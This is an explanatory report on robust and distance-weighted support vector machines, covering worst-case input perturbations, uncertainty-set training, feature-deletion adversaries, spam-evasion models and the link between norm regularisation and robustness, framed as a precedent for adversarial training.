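# Robust and distance-weighted support vector machines as a precedent for adversarial training

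## What is a support vector machine, and what does perturbing its input do?

A support vector machine (SVM) sorts examples into two classes. It learns a boundary from labelled examples, placing it as far as possible from the nearest ones. The idea goes back to work by Vladimir Vapnik and others in the 1960s and took its modern form in the early 1990s. From about 2002, researchers began to train SVMs and related linear classifiers to withstand worst-case changes to their inputs. Adversarial training, now a standard defence for neural networks, uses the same approach. It alters the training inputs to do the most damage, then fits the model to the altered versions. The most damaging change can be found with one line of algebra for a linear SVM, but for a neural network it takes a search that may miss it.

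### The linear classifier and its margin

An example is a list of numbers, written as a vector x, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image or the count of each word in an email. Its label y is +1 or −1. A linear classifier has a weight for each coordinate, collected in a vector w, and an offset b. It computes the score w·x + b, the weighted sum of the coordinates plus the offset, and predicts +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. The boundary is the set of points with score zero, which is a line in two dimensions and a hyperplane in higher dimensions.

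Multiplying the score by the label gives the score margin, y(w·x + b), which is positive exactly when the classifier gets the example right. Its size means little by itself, because doubling w and b doubles every score margin without moving the boundary. The distance from x to the boundary, meaning the size of the smallest change to x that reaches it, does not depend on that scaling. The Euclidean distance is |w·x + b| divided by the length of w. Many authors call both quantities the "margin", which causes a lot of confusion.

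Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, begin with separable data, where at least one hyperplane classifies every training point correctly. Usually infinitely many do. To choose among them, fix the scale so that the nearest points have a score margin of exactly 1. Those points then lie at distance 1/‖w‖₂ from the boundary, where ‖w‖₂ is the Euclidean length of w, so the boundary farthest from the data is the one with the shortest w:

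minimise ‖w‖₂² subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every training example i.

The points at score margin 1 are the support vectors. They alone determine the boundary, so deleting every other training point would not move it. Cortes and Vapnik cite a result that the expected error on a new example is at most the expected number of support vectors divided by the number of training examples. This bound does not include the dimension of the data.

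Real data are often not separable, and then no w meets all the constraints. Finding the hyperplane with the fewest training errors is NP-complete in general, which in practice rules it out for large problems. Cortes and Vapnik instead charge each point for the amount by which it falls short. In the version now standard the charge is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b)). A point with score margin 1 or more pays nothing, a point on the boundary pays 1, and a point with score margin −2 pays 3. A correctly classified point still pays something if its score margin is below 1. Training then means solving

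minimise r(w, b) + Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)),

where r(w, b) is a penalty, typically a norm of w or its square. Adding such a penalty is called regularisation. The textbook reason for it is that small weights keep the classifier from fitting accidents of the training set, though Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that the norm penalty is also a form of protection against perturbed inputs.

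Kernels extend support vector machines to curved boundaries. The method maps each x to a longer vector, such as one that also includes the products of its coordinates, and looks for a hyperplane in that larger feature space. Cortes and Vapnik mention that this space can have a billion dimensions for polynomials of degree 4 or 5 on 200 input coordinates. Training and prediction use the mapped examples only through their dot products, which a kernel function K(x, x′) computes directly from the original inputs. The classifier is still linear in the feature space but generally not in x, so the algebra below does not carry over to perturbations of x without further work.

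### The worst case for a linear score

Suppose somebody replaces x with x + δ, where the perturbation δ has norm at most ε. The new score margin is

y(w·(x + δ) + b) = y(w·x + b) + y(w·δ).

Only the last term depends on δ, so the attacker's whole task is to make y(w·δ) as negative as possible. The dual norm of w, written ‖w‖∗, is by definition the largest value that w·δ can take when δ has norm at most 1. With a budget of ε the largest value is ε‖w‖∗. A norm treats δ and −δ alike, so the lowest value is −ε‖w‖∗, and the sign of y makes no difference. Hence

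the worst score margin = y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖∗.

This equality is exact. The subtracted term does not contain x, so the worst perturbation lowers every example's score margin by the same amount, and a single δ is the worst perturbation for every member of a class. Since the hinge loss never falls as the score margin shrinks, the worst hinge loss is max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b) + ε‖w‖∗).

In any norm, the distance from a point to the boundary is the absolute score divided by ‖w‖∗, which follows from setting the worst score margin to zero. In *Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane*, Mangasarian (1997) used a similar closed-form projection of a point onto a plane to build a classifier that minimises the total distance from the misclassified points to the boundary.

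Three norms matter most, and the attacker's best δ is easy to find for each. The l2 norm is Euclidean length. The best δ points directly opposite to w, and the dual norm is also l2. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any one coordinate, so the attacker can move every coordinate by the full ε, each against the sign of its weight. The total damage is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is the l1 norm of w. The l1 norm of δ is the total absolute change over all coordinates. The attacker does the most damage by putting all of that change into the coordinate with the largest absolute weight, and the dual norm is l-infinity.

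Take w = (3, 4), b = −5, and a point x = (3, 1) with label +1. The score is 9 + 4 − 5 = 8, and the score margin is also 8.

| Norm that limits the change | Dual norm of w | Change that flips the label | Where the point reaches the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| l2 | √(9 + 16) = 5 | 8/5 = 1.6 | (2.04, −0.28) |
| l-infinity | 3 + 4 = 7 | 8/7 ≈ 1.14 | (1.86, −0.14) |
| l1 | max(3, 4) = 4 | 8/4 = 2 | (3, −1) |

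Perturbations of exactly these sizes move the point onto the boundary, and larger ones move it across. The hinge loss becomes positive at slightly smaller sizes, once the score margin drops below 1. This happens when the perturbation exceeds 1.4 in l2, 1 in l-infinity or 1.75 in l1.

### Why the norm changes the answer

The three rows use the same classifier and the same point, and differ only in the norm that measures the size of a change. An l-infinity budget of 1 lets both coordinates move by 1, a change with l2 length √2 and l1 length 2. An l-infinity attacker can therefore make larger changes with the same ε, and needs a smaller ε to flip the label.

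The gap is modest in two dimensions but widens quickly as the number of coordinates grows. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) analyses two Gaussian (bell-shaped) classes centred at μ and −μ, with unit variance in every direction. If w has Euclidean length 1, an l-infinity attacker reduces the useful separation from μ·w to μ·w − ε‖w‖₁. When the weight is spread evenly over d coordinates, ‖w‖₁ equals √d. A 28-by-28 image has 784 pixels, so for such a classifier a change of 0.1 per pixel lowers the separation by 2.8.

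The perturbation budget should allow changes that preserve the true class and exclude those that alter it. In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) argue that no single norm achieves this for all images. A robustness figure therefore means little without its norm and budget. For nearly black-and-white images such as handwritten digits, they think l-infinity is probably the better choice. Their counterexample uses pale drawings of a basketball, a soccer ball and an umbrella, where any two pictures differ by less than 0.11 at every pixel. An l-infinity budget of 0.11 would let an attacker turn the basketball into the soccer ball, but an l2 ball of about the same volume would exclude that change.

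The norm used to measure perturbations also determines which boundary is safest, meaning the one that keeps every training point in a separable set correctly classified at the largest possible ε. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) substitutes the dual norm for the worst δ, which reduces the problem to minimising ‖w‖∗ while keeping every score margin at 1 or above. For l2 perturbations this is exactly the separable SVM. For l-infinity perturbations, the problem is to minimise the l1 norm of w instead, which generally gives a different boundary.

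Even the most robust linear classifier for a task can be fooled by a tiny perturbation. Fawzi and colleagues describe a toy problem of telling images with one vertical line from images with one horizontal line, where every pixel is also slightly brighter in the first class and slightly darker in the second. A linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly by adding up the pixel values and ignoring the orientation of the line. An almost invisible shift in brightness flips its answer, yet no other perfectly accurate linear classifier has a larger average distance from the images to the boundary on this task.

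### Four things called robustness

An SVM can be robust in one sense and fragile in another.

The most basic requirement is that a classifier handle noisy or missing inputs, such as readings from a drifting sensor or a blank field in a form. Nobody chooses these errors to cause a wrong label, but they can still cause one. In the worked example, setting the second coordinate to zero gives a score of 4 and the right label, while setting the first to zero gives a score of −1 and the wrong label.

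An attacker can deliberately alter an input at test time to get it past a trained classifier. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks, calls this evasion and traces early demonstrations to 2004 work on linear spam filters. Fawzi and colleagues proved that linear classifiers can tolerate random noise larger than the smallest harmful change by a factor that grows as √d, where d is the number of input dimensions. This is because a random direction in many dimensions is nearly perpendicular to the weight vector w, so moving along it hardly changes the score.

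They also measured the gap on a linear SVM trained to tell handwritten 4s from 5s, with images scaled to length 1. Its test error was 7 percent. An l2 change of 0.08 was enough on average to flip a label, whereas random noise had to reach 0.97 before more than 1 percent of the draws did so. Testing the classifier with random noise would therefore have greatly overstated its robustness. The harmful changes were also small compared with the average distance from an image to the nearest one of the other digit, which was 0.72.

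Poisoning is an attack on the training data. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, added one mislabelled image to the training set of a linear SVM for pairs of handwritten digits and adjusted its pixels step by step to raise the error on held-out images. In the runs they display, that one image raised the classification error from 2–5 percent to 15–20 percent. The training sets had only 100 images, and the attacker knew the data and controlled the label of the added point. Still, the worst-case formula above does not guard against this attack, because it takes w as given and the poisoner changes w.

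Robust statistics deals with outliers by measuring how far an estimate moves when a small part of the data comes from some other distribution. One of its tools, the influence function, gives the effect of an infinitesimal contamination at a chosen point. *On Robustness Properties of Convex Risk Minimization Methods for Pattern Recognition* (Christmann and Steinwart, 2004) gives conditions under which this effect exists and stays bounded for a family of methods that includes SVMs. This is consistent with the poisoning result. One image in a hundred is far from infinitesimal, and Biggio and colleagues had to cap the size of their attack point because the damage has no upper limit with a linear kernel.

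The rest of this report mainly covers noisy or missing inputs and deliberate changes to inputs at test time. These problems share a mathematical form, since a method that withstands the worst change within a given limit also withstands any accidental change within that limit.

### Training for the worst case

That form comes from robust optimisation, a branch of mathematical optimisation in which one picks the decision whose worst outcome is least bad. One first states which perturbations to guard against. This collection is the uncertainty set, written N. For an SVM the problem is then

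min over (w, b) of max over (δ₁, …, δₘ) in N of { r(w, b) + Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·(xᵢ + δᵢ) + b)) }.

For any candidate w and b, an imagined adversary chooses the perturbations of the m training examples that make the total loss largest. The learner then chooses the w and b for which that largest loss is smallest. The perturbed training points represent the perturbed inputs the classifier will receive later. This adversary acts after the learner has chosen w and b, unlike a poisoner, who acts before the learner has trained.

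The shape of N is a modelling decision with large consequences. If each example has its own budget of ε, all of them can suffer their worst change together. The inner maximum then disappears, because the closed form already supplies it, and what remains is

minimise r(w, b) + Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) + ε‖w‖∗).

Xu and colleagues object that such sets are too pessimistic because every point in the sample can have its worst-case error at once, so they limit the total perturbation instead.

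With a convex penalty, the per-point problem stays convex, so any local minimum is a global one. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues, 2024) presents solvers that use this convexity to handle large linear problems and converge much faster than the methods developed for deep learning. A neural network's score is not linear in x, so no dual norm gives the inner maximum. Adversarial training then has to run an attack to search for a damaging δ, and repeat the search as the weights change.

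## How did the first robust SVMs guard individual examples?

Much of the early work on robust SVMs addressed measurement error, not attackers. An ordinary SVM treats every training input as exact, although sensors have known errors and missing table entries are often filled in with estimates. *Second Order Cone Programming Approaches for Handling Missing and Uncertain Data* (Shivaswamy, Bhattacharyya and Smola, 2006) replaced each training point with a probability distribution and assumed that only its mean x̄ and covariance matrix Σ were known. The covariance matrix records how uncertain each coordinate is and how the errors in different coordinates vary together. The paper treated the labels as certain.

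### From a probability to an ellipsoid

The ordinary SVM constraint is y(w·x + b) ≥ 1 − ξ. The slack ξ ≥ 0 plays the role of the hinge loss: it is the amount by which the point falls short. When x is random, Shivaswamy and colleagues ask only that the constraint hold with a probability of at least κ, a number the user picks:

Pr{ y(w·x + b) ≥ 1 − ξ } ≥ κ.

This is a chance constraint, and it must hold for all of the infinitely many distributions with the given mean and covariance. (The paper's formulas switch between κ and 1 − κ; here κ is always the required probability.)

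The multivariate Chebyshev inequality reduces them to one condition. The score margin has mean y(w·x̄ + b) and standard deviation √(wᵀΣw). Let d be the number of standard deviations by which that mean exceeds 1 − ξ. The inequality puts the largest possible probability of falling to 1 − ξ or below at 1/(1 + d²). A lopsided distribution reaches this limit: it puts probability 1/(1 + d²) at a point d standard deviations below the mean, and all the rest 1/d standard deviations above it. The chance constraint therefore holds for every distribution if 1/(1 + d²) ≤ 1 − κ. Solving for d gives

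y(w·x̄ + b) ≥ 1 − ξ + γ√(wᵀΣw), with γ = √(κ/(1 − κ)).

The safety factor γ is the number of standard deviations of room the point needs. If the noise is Gaussian, the same constraint holds with a smaller factor, the κ-quantile of the standard normal distribution. At κ = 0.9 the factor is 3 for an arbitrary distribution and about 1.28 for Gaussian noise. At κ = 0.99 the factors are 9.95 and 2.33, so the extra room needed when the shape of the noise is unknown grows as κ approaches 1.

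The constraint also has a geometric reading that doesn't involve probability. Consider the ellipsoid around x̄ that contains every x with (x − x̄)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − x̄) ≤ γ². The lowest score margin in it is y(w·x̄ + b) − γ√(wᵀΣw), so when ξ is zero, the constraint keeps the whole ellipsoid on the correct side with the usual margin. The ellipsoid acts as a perturbation budget for each example, and its shape can differ between examples. If every coordinate has the same independent error σ, the ellipsoid is a ball of radius γσ, and the subtracted term becomes γσ‖w‖₂, the l2 worst case derived earlier.

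In the earlier example with w = (3, 4) and b = −5, the point (3, 1) with label +1 has a score margin of 8. Suppose the first coordinate is an estimate with a standard deviation of 1 and the second is exact. The score margin then has a standard deviation of 3. At κ = 0.9, protection against any distribution requires a score margin of 1 + 3 × 3 = 10, so the point has a slack of 2. Under Gaussian noise the required margin is about 4.8, so the slack is zero.

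The full training problem is

minimise ½‖w‖₂² + C Σᵢ ξᵢ subject to the constraint above for every example, and ξᵢ ≥ 0,

where C sets the price of slack. It is a second-order cone programme, a convex problem in which some constraints limit the Euclidean length of one linear expression by the value of another. Standard solvers handle such problems efficiently.

If the set around an example is a polyhedron, training remains a quadratic programme like the ordinary SVM, because a linear inequality that holds at every corner holds everywhere between them. If the set is the path an image traces as it rotates or shifts, training can become a semidefinite programme, which Shivaswamy and colleagues call tractable only for tens to hundreds of examples. For sets that are hard to handle exactly, they suggest drawing random points from the set and imposing the ordinary constraint on each. The number of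 draws needed grows in proportion to the number of weights. For a 784-pixel image, it takes several hundred thousand draws per example to be 99 percent confident that at most 1 percent of the set violates the constraint, and an attacker would look for points in that 1 percent.

Lanckriet, El Ghaoui and colleagues (2002), in *A Robust Minimax Approach to Classification*, specified a mean and covariance for each class instead of each point, and minimised the worst-case misclassification probability over all pairs of class distributions with those moments. Bhattacharyya, Pannagadatta and Smola (2004), in *A Second Order Cone Programming Formulation for Classifying Missing Data*, derived the Gaussian version of the per-point constraint. Trafalis and Gilbert (2006), in *Robust classification and regression using support vector machines*, dropped probabilities and bounded the perturbation of each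 input directly. Their problems are linear or second-order cone programmes, depending on the norm used for the bound. By the dual-norm formula, an l2 bound adds a Euclidean length to the constraint, while l1 and l-infinity bounds add terms that linear constraints can express.

### Tests on missing data

This method suits missing values because the procedure that estimates them also estimates how uncertain those estimates are. Shivaswamy and colleagues fit a mean and covariance to each class, predict the missing coordinates from the observed ones, and keep the covariance that the prediction doesn't explain. Observed coordinates get zero variance, so the ellipsoid extends only in the missing directions, and a complete example has no ellipsoid. They compare the method with an SVM that treats the same filled-in values as exact.

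At test time the label is unknown, so the method fills in an incomplete input twice, once assuming each class. It keeps the version that lies more standard deviations from the boundary and predicts the class for the side that version falls on.

One experiment separated handwritten 3s from 8s. The researchers deleted 75 percent of the pixels from half of the training images and from every test image, and averaged the results over ten random repetitions. The robust classifier had the lower error on all three of their measures. Its lower rate of actual mistakes is better evidence than its result on the measure that counts an error whenever any part of a test input's ellipsoid is on the wrong side of the boundary, because that measure is close to what the robust classifier minimises in training.

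They repeated the comparison on three small public datasets covering heart disease, radar returns from the ionosphere and sonar signals. They deleted half the features from every test example and from 50 or 90 percent of the training examples. With a suitable γ, the robust classifier came close to the error of an SVM trained and tested on complete data. They report these error rates only as curves over a range of γ and do not choose γ on separate data, so the best point on each curve makes the method look somewhat better than it is.

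The 2004 experiments suggest that the robust classifier is worth the extra work when many values are missing. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also deleted half the features from 50 or 90 percent of the examples. The robust classifier's worst-case error was only marginally lower at 50 percent but clearly lower at 90 percent. Raising κ did not increase its ordinary error. They concluded that filling in the gaps and ignoring the uncertainty works about as well when few values are missing.

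### Moving the points the other way

Bi and Zhang, in *Support Vector Classification with Input Data Uncertainty*, also from 2004, started with the same kind of uncertainty and drew the opposite conclusion. They assume that the true input lies within a distance δ of the observed one, and they pick the position that makes the example easiest to classify. For a linear classifier this shifts each point by δ away from the boundary, towards its own side, and the constraint becomes

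y(w·x + b) + δ‖w‖₂ ≥ 1 − ξ.

The sign of the norm term is flipped. The reasoning is that noise may have pushed a good training point across the boundary, so a very uncertain point should have little influence on where the boundary goes.

The flipped sign also makes the problem non-convex as written. Shivaswamy and colleagues note that their Gaussian constraint takes this form when κ is below 0.5, where γ is negative. Bi and Zhang alternate between fitting an ordinary SVM and shifting the points. For linear classifiers, they also give a convex version that replaces ‖w‖₂ in the constraint with a preset upper limit and relies on the solution reaching that limit.

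Bi and Zhang's method also beat the standard SVM. On a two-dimensional problem with noisy training points and clean test points, it cut the average error from 8.9 to 6.1 percent with 20 training examples, and from 2.1 to 1.6 percent with 150. In separating odd from even handwritten digits under random rotations of up to 8 degrees, it cut the error from 18.9 to 16.1 percent with 500 training images. These results are compatible with those for the cone programme because the two methods have different aims. Bi and Zhang try to recover the classifier that clean data would have produced, whereas the cone programme is designed for future inputs that are as uncertain as the training inputs. The optimistic version does not protect against an attacker, who moves inputs towards the boundary.

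### An opponent who deletes features

In *Nightmare at Test Time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) considered features that are present in training but vanish later. A word that marks spam one month, such as "hurricane", may be absent the next, and camera pixels can fail. Since nobody knows which features will vanish, Globerson and Roweis imagined an adversary who sees the classifier and zeroes up to K features in each example, choosing a different set for each one.

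Feature j contributes ywⱼxⱼ to the score margin, and deleting it removes exactly that amount. The adversary's best move is therefore to delete the K features with the largest contributions, which it can find by sorting. In the worked example the two coordinates contribute 9 and 4, so with K = 1 the adversary deletes the first, which flips the predicted label. Globerson and Roweis do not let the adversary change the offset.

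The worst-case hinge loss is max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b) + s), where s is the sum of the K largest contributions. Here s replaces the ε‖w‖∗ of the norm-based formula. Unlike that term, s depends on x, because deleting a feature changes w·x more when the feature's value is large.

Training still has to minimise over w while s is itself a maximum over all sets of K features. One could write a separate constraint for each set, but with 57 features and K = 10 there are about 43 billion sets per example. Globerson and Roweis avoid this with linear programming duality. They first allow fractional deletions αⱼ between 0 and 1 that add up to K. This does not help the adversary, because a linear function reaches its maximum at a corner, and every corner here is a set of whole deletions. The maximisation is now a linear programme, and its dual has the same value:

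s = min over z and v of { Kz + Σⱼ vⱼ } subject to z + vⱼ ≥ ywⱼxⱼ and vⱼ ≥ 0.

Here z is a threshold, and vⱼ covers any part of contribution j above it. When z equals the K-th largest contribution, the total equals the sum of the K largest.

The adversary's maximum has become a minimum, so it can merge with the learner's own minimisation:

minimise ½‖w‖₂² + C Σᵢ ξᵢ
subject to ξᵢ ≥ 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) + Kzᵢ + Σⱼ vᵢⱼ, zᵢ + vᵢⱼ ≥ yᵢwⱼxᵢⱼ, ξᵢ ≥ 0 and vᵢⱼ ≥ 0.

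This is a convex quadratic programme that solves the game exactly. It needs roughly one extra variable for every feature of every example. Globerson and Roweis put the practical limit at around a thousand examples with a thousand features each. A problem of that size has about a million variables, compared with about two thousand for an ordinary SVM.

The first experiment used an artificial problem with 20 features, one of them far more informative than the rest. That feature was deleted from test examples with increasing probability. The SVM's error rose steadily as deletion became more likely, while the error of the robust classifier, trained with K = 1, stayed roughly constant.

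For handwritten digits, they took 12 pairs of digits that were hard for an SVM to separate and trained on only 50 images of each digit. They deleted up to 150 of the 784 pixels from each test image. Error rose for both classifiers, but more slowly for the robust one. The adversary's choices in training look sensible. Deleting its 50 chosen pixels from a 5 left something much like a 3, and doing the same to a 9 left a 7. For 4s against 7s with 50 pixels missing, the best K was 25. A smaller K was enough because the test deletions were random, which does less harm than deleting the worst 50 pixels.

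On a public collection of 4,601 emails described by 57 features, again with 50 training examples, the robust classifier beat the SVM even when no features were deleted. Globerson and Roweis suggest that the SVM overfitted the tiny training set or that the mix of emails changed over time. On 5,000 emails from one author's mailbox, the robust classifier was ahead up to 20 deletions, after which both classifiers did no better than giving every email the more common label.

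These tests show that preparing for the worst deletions helps against random ones, but they do not measure performance under the worst deletions. Globerson and Roweis also tuned K on held-out examples with the same amount of deletion as the test set. A user who does not know how many features will fail cannot tune K this way.

### Spreading the weight

Dekel and Shamir (2008), in *Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features*, kept an adversary that deletes features but changed the penalty on the weights. The usual l2 penalty still allows one very large weight. If some feature equalled the correct label, an l2-penalised classifier would put most of its weight on that feature and fail once it was deleted. An l1 penalty favours even fewer nonzero weights. Dekel and Shamir instead capped the absolute value of every weight, which limits the l-infinity norm of w and forces the classifier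 to rely on many features.

The right penalty for l-infinity perturbations was the l1 norm, which seems to be the opposite advice because the attackers differ. An attacker who can change every pixel slightly can exploit every nonzero weight, so the defence keeps the sum of the absolute weights small. If the attacker can instead wipe out a few pixels, the largest weights are the most useful targets, so the defence keeps those small. The l-infinity norm is dual to the l1 norm, so capping the largest weight guards against perturbations with a bounded l1 norm.

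Dekel and Shamir also give each feature a value, such as the cost of a medical test, and let the adversary delete any set of features whose total value is at most N. The classifier must reach a higher score margin when more of the value remains. The full problem has a constraint for every set the adversary may delete, but duality again reduces it to a manageable size, this time as a linear programme. The reduction is exact when every value is 0 or 1 and approximate otherwise.

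Their second algorithm is closer to what neural networks use now. It reads the training examples one at a time. For each example, the adversary deletes the features whose removal most hurts the current classifier. If the loss is positive, the algorithm corrects the weights of the remaining features, and it then clips any weight that exceeds the cap. The final classifier averages the weights from all the steps. A longer version of the paper, Dekel, Shamir and Xiao (2009), calls this algorithm the more practical choice because their linear programme needed a server with 16 gigabytes of memory for a standard set of digit images.

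A small artificial test shows the danger of concentrated weights. Dekel and Shamir generated 1,000 examples with 20 ordinary features, flipped 20 percent of the labels at random, and added two features that each copied the resulting label. With one copy deleted at test time, both the SVM and the robust classifier made no errors. With both copies deleted, the SVM's error rose to 47.7 percent, close to chance, while the robust classifier's was 22 percent, close to the best possible. However, the settings favored the robust classifier, because Dekel and Shamir had given each copy a value of 10 and every other feature a value of 1, and had set N to 20, exactly enough to delete both copies.

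The 2009 experiments used a stronger test than random deletion. A simulated adversary deleted features from each test example, starting with those that did the most damage per unit of value, until the budget ran out. When features have unequal values, this greedy order does not always find the worst set. In the deletion tests, the new algorithms beat the standard SVM on all four datasets. They matched the method of Globerson and Roweis on tumour and spam data and beat it on two sets of digit images, where neighbouring pixels carry much the same information and spreading the weight does little harm.

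The digit results depend on Dekel and colleagues' choice to give higher values to pixels that are more informative about the label, so that deleting them used more of the adversary's budget. They report that when every pixel had the same value, even a small budget let the adversary devastate all the classifiers, including their own. They argue that a designer could protect the important pixels with more reliable sensors. That is plausible for hardware faults, but an attacker who can edit the image file can change an informative pixel as easily as a blank one.

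### Spam that imitates legitimate mail

A spammer can do more than delete features. In *Adversarial Support Vector Machine Learning*, Zhou, Kantarcioglu and colleagues (2012) let the attacker change feature values, but only in malicious examples, since a spammer cannot edit other people's legitimate mail. They trained SVMs against two attack models.

In the free-range model, the attacker can move each feature a fraction C_f of the way to either end of its valid range. C_f = 0 means no attack, and C_f = 1 lets a malicious example go anywhere. The restrained model reflects the attacker's own costs, because a spam message rewritten to look entirely innocent no longer sells anything. Each feature can move only towards a target, such as the average legitimate example. If x is the current value and t the target, the feature can cover at most this fraction of the gap:

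C_ξ(1 − C_δ|t − x|/(|t| + |x|)).

With both constants at 1, a feature can move two-thirds of the way from 2 to 1, but cannot move at all from 2 toward −1. A larger C_ξ or a smaller C_δ makes the attack stronger. In both models the attacker's problem is linear once w is fixed, so the same duality step gives a convex quadratic programme.

To test the classifiers, Zhou and colleagues moved each malicious example a fraction of the way towards a randomly chosen legitimate one. At a fraction of 1, the two are identical and no classifier can tell them apart. The table gives accuracy in percent at smaller fractions, on email spam and on spam web pages. The attack constants are C_δ = 0.5 and C_ξ = 1 for email, and C_δ = 1 and C_ξ = 0.5 for web pages, where 0.5 is the middle setting. The standard SVM's figures come from the free-range runs; its figures in the restrained runs differ by at most 2.2 points.

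| Data | Classifier | No attack | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Standard SVM | 88.1 | 80.9 | 74.2 | 68.0 |
| Email | Free-range | 87.0 | 86.0 | 83.6 | 80.4 |
| Email | Restrained | 87.4 | 86.0 | 84.9 | 80.4 |
| Web pages | Standard SVM | 87.4 | 76.9 | 64.4 | 53.4 |
| Web pages | Free-range | 68.4 | 64.9 | 61.7 | 65.8 |
| Web pages | Restrained | 85.5 | 83.3 | 77.2 | 64.1 |

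On email, either kind of robust training lowers accuracy by about a point when there is no attack and raises it by more than 12 points under the strongest attack shown. On web pages, where the classes overlap more, the free-range model lowers accuracy by 19 points when there is no attack. At C_f = 0.9 its accuracy is 60.6 percent at every attack strength, the same as that of a classifier that gives every page the same label.

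When there is no attack, the restrained model's accuracy on web pages falls from 87.3 percent at C_ξ = 0.1 to 82.2 percent at C_ξ = 0.9. These figures support Zhou and colleagues' claim that the model loses no accuracy without an attack only for mild settings. The simulated attack also does not use the classifier's weights, so an attacker who used them could do more damage for the same amount of movement. Later researchers tested SVMs against attacks that use the weights.

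### Is it too cautious to guard every point?

All the robust methods in this section give each example its own budget, which Xu and colleagues consider too pessimistic. Their criticism is reasonable for accidental noise. If each of 100 training points independently has a 10 percent chance of landing at the bad end of its range, about ten will, and the chance that all 100 do is 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The web-page results show that such caution can hurt performance when the budget is also too large.

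Separate budgets make the computation easy, because the adversary's problem splits into one small problem per example. Globerson and Roweis also considered an adversary who must delete the same K features from every example. They call this version less pessimistic, but it is harder to solve. Although the learner's problem stays convex, finding the worst common set means trying the possible sets one by one, which is often impractical at the values of K they needed, around 10. The total budget that Xu and colleagues prefer, however, leads to a problem with a simple solution.

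The objection is much weaker when the perturbations come from an attacker at test time, because the attacker can alter every input as it is sent. Editing one spam message does not limit how much the attacker can edit the next. The average loss under attack is therefore the average of each input's worst-case loss, which is the quantity computed under a per-point budget.

Dekel and colleagues argue that caution also helps when data is missing for reasons that are neither malicious nor purely random. Patients may lack different medical tests because of their insurance or a spoiled blood sample, for example, and a classifier that tolerates the worst combination of gaps also tolerates these. Against real opponents, they add, a robust classifier lasts longer before its owner has to replace it. Neither argument is a reason to guard inputs that no attacker controls, and Zhou and colleagues accordingly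 left the legitimate examples unchanged.

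## When is regularisation the same as robustness?

Replacing the separate budgets with a single total budget turns the robust problem back into an ordinary SVM. Xu and colleagues proved that if no hyperplane separates the two classes, guarding against all perturbations whose sizes add up to at most c is the same as adding c‖w‖∗ to the ordinary training loss. Training an SVM with a norm penalty on such data therefore already produces a robust classifier. But this protection is much weaker than a budget of c for every example, and the equality can fail when the classes are separable.

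### The theorem

For non-separable training data and any w and b,

max over Σᵢ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ c of { Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·(xᵢ + δᵢ) + b)) } = c‖w‖∗ + Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)).

The left side is the worst total hinge loss under a total budget of c. The right side is what an SVM with a norm penalty minimises. The two sides are equal for every w and b, so the two training problems have the same solutions.

The textbook SVM penalises the square of the norm, but because the hinge loss and the norm are both convex, each squared penalty gives the same classifier as some unsquared one. Their coefficients differ. If the squared penalty is ½λ‖w‖₂² and training ends at a nonzero weight vector ŵ, the matching budget is c = λ‖ŵ‖₂, which is known only after training.

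Xu and colleagues state the theorem for a wider family of uncertainty sets, which they build in two stages. The first stage defines the atomic uncertainty set, N₀, which contains the possible perturbations δ of a single example. N₀ must contain zero, and for every w, the upper limit of w·δ over N₀ must be finite and equal to that of −w·δ. Balls and ellipsoids centred on zero meet these conditions, but a lopsided polygon may not.

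The second stage covers all m training examples at once. A sublinear aggregated uncertainty set N contains every case in which one example suffers any perturbation from N₀ and the rest stay where they are. It contains only combinations of the form (α₁δ₁, …, αₘδₘ), where each δᵢ comes from N₀ and the shares αᵢ are non-negative and add up to 1. The total budget is one such set, with N₀ a ball of radius c. Another lets only one example move, by up to c. A third requires Σᵢ√(c‖δᵢ‖) ≤ c, which allows less total movement when more than one example moves, so two examples that move equally far can each move only c/4. All three sets give the same penalty, c‖w‖∗. In general, the penalty is the supremum of w·δ over δ in N₀.

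### Why the two sides are equal

Let qᵢ be the score margin of example i, L the ordinary total hinge loss, and p = c‖w‖∗ the largest reduction in a single score margin that the whole budget allows. The proof shows that the worst loss is at least L + p and at most L + p, so it equals L + p.

The first half follows from the fact that no hyperplane classifies every example correctly, so some example t has qₜ ≤ 0. Its hinge loss is already positive, so each unit decrease in its score margin raises that loss by one unit. An adversary who uses the entire budget on this example raises its loss from 1 − qₜ to 1 − qₜ + p. The other losses do not change, so the total is L + p.

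For the second half, take any joint perturbation in the set. Example i receives a share αᵢ of the budget, so its score margin falls by at most αᵢp. The hinge loss never rises by more than the score margin falls:

max(0, 1 − qᵢ + αᵢp) ≤ max(0, 1 − qᵢ) + αᵢp.

Summing over the examples gives at most L + p, because the shares add up to 1.

The argument requires only one example with a score margin of 1 or less, and non-separable data contain such an example for every choice of w and b.

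### Total and per-point budgets

Suppose that ‖w‖∗ = 1, that three training examples have score margins of 3, 0.5 and −1, and that c = 0.6. The table compares a total budget of 0.6, all used on the third example, with a budget of 0.6 for each example.

| Score margin | Ordinary loss | Worst loss, total budget | Worst loss, per-point budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
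| −1 | 2 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Sum | 2.5 | 3.1 | 3.7 |

The total budget adds exactly c‖w‖∗ = 0.6 to the hinge loss, which matches the theorem. The adversary could add the same amount by using the whole budget on the second example or by splitting it between the second and the third. Using it on the first would add nothing, since the hinge loss is still zero at a score margin of 2.4.

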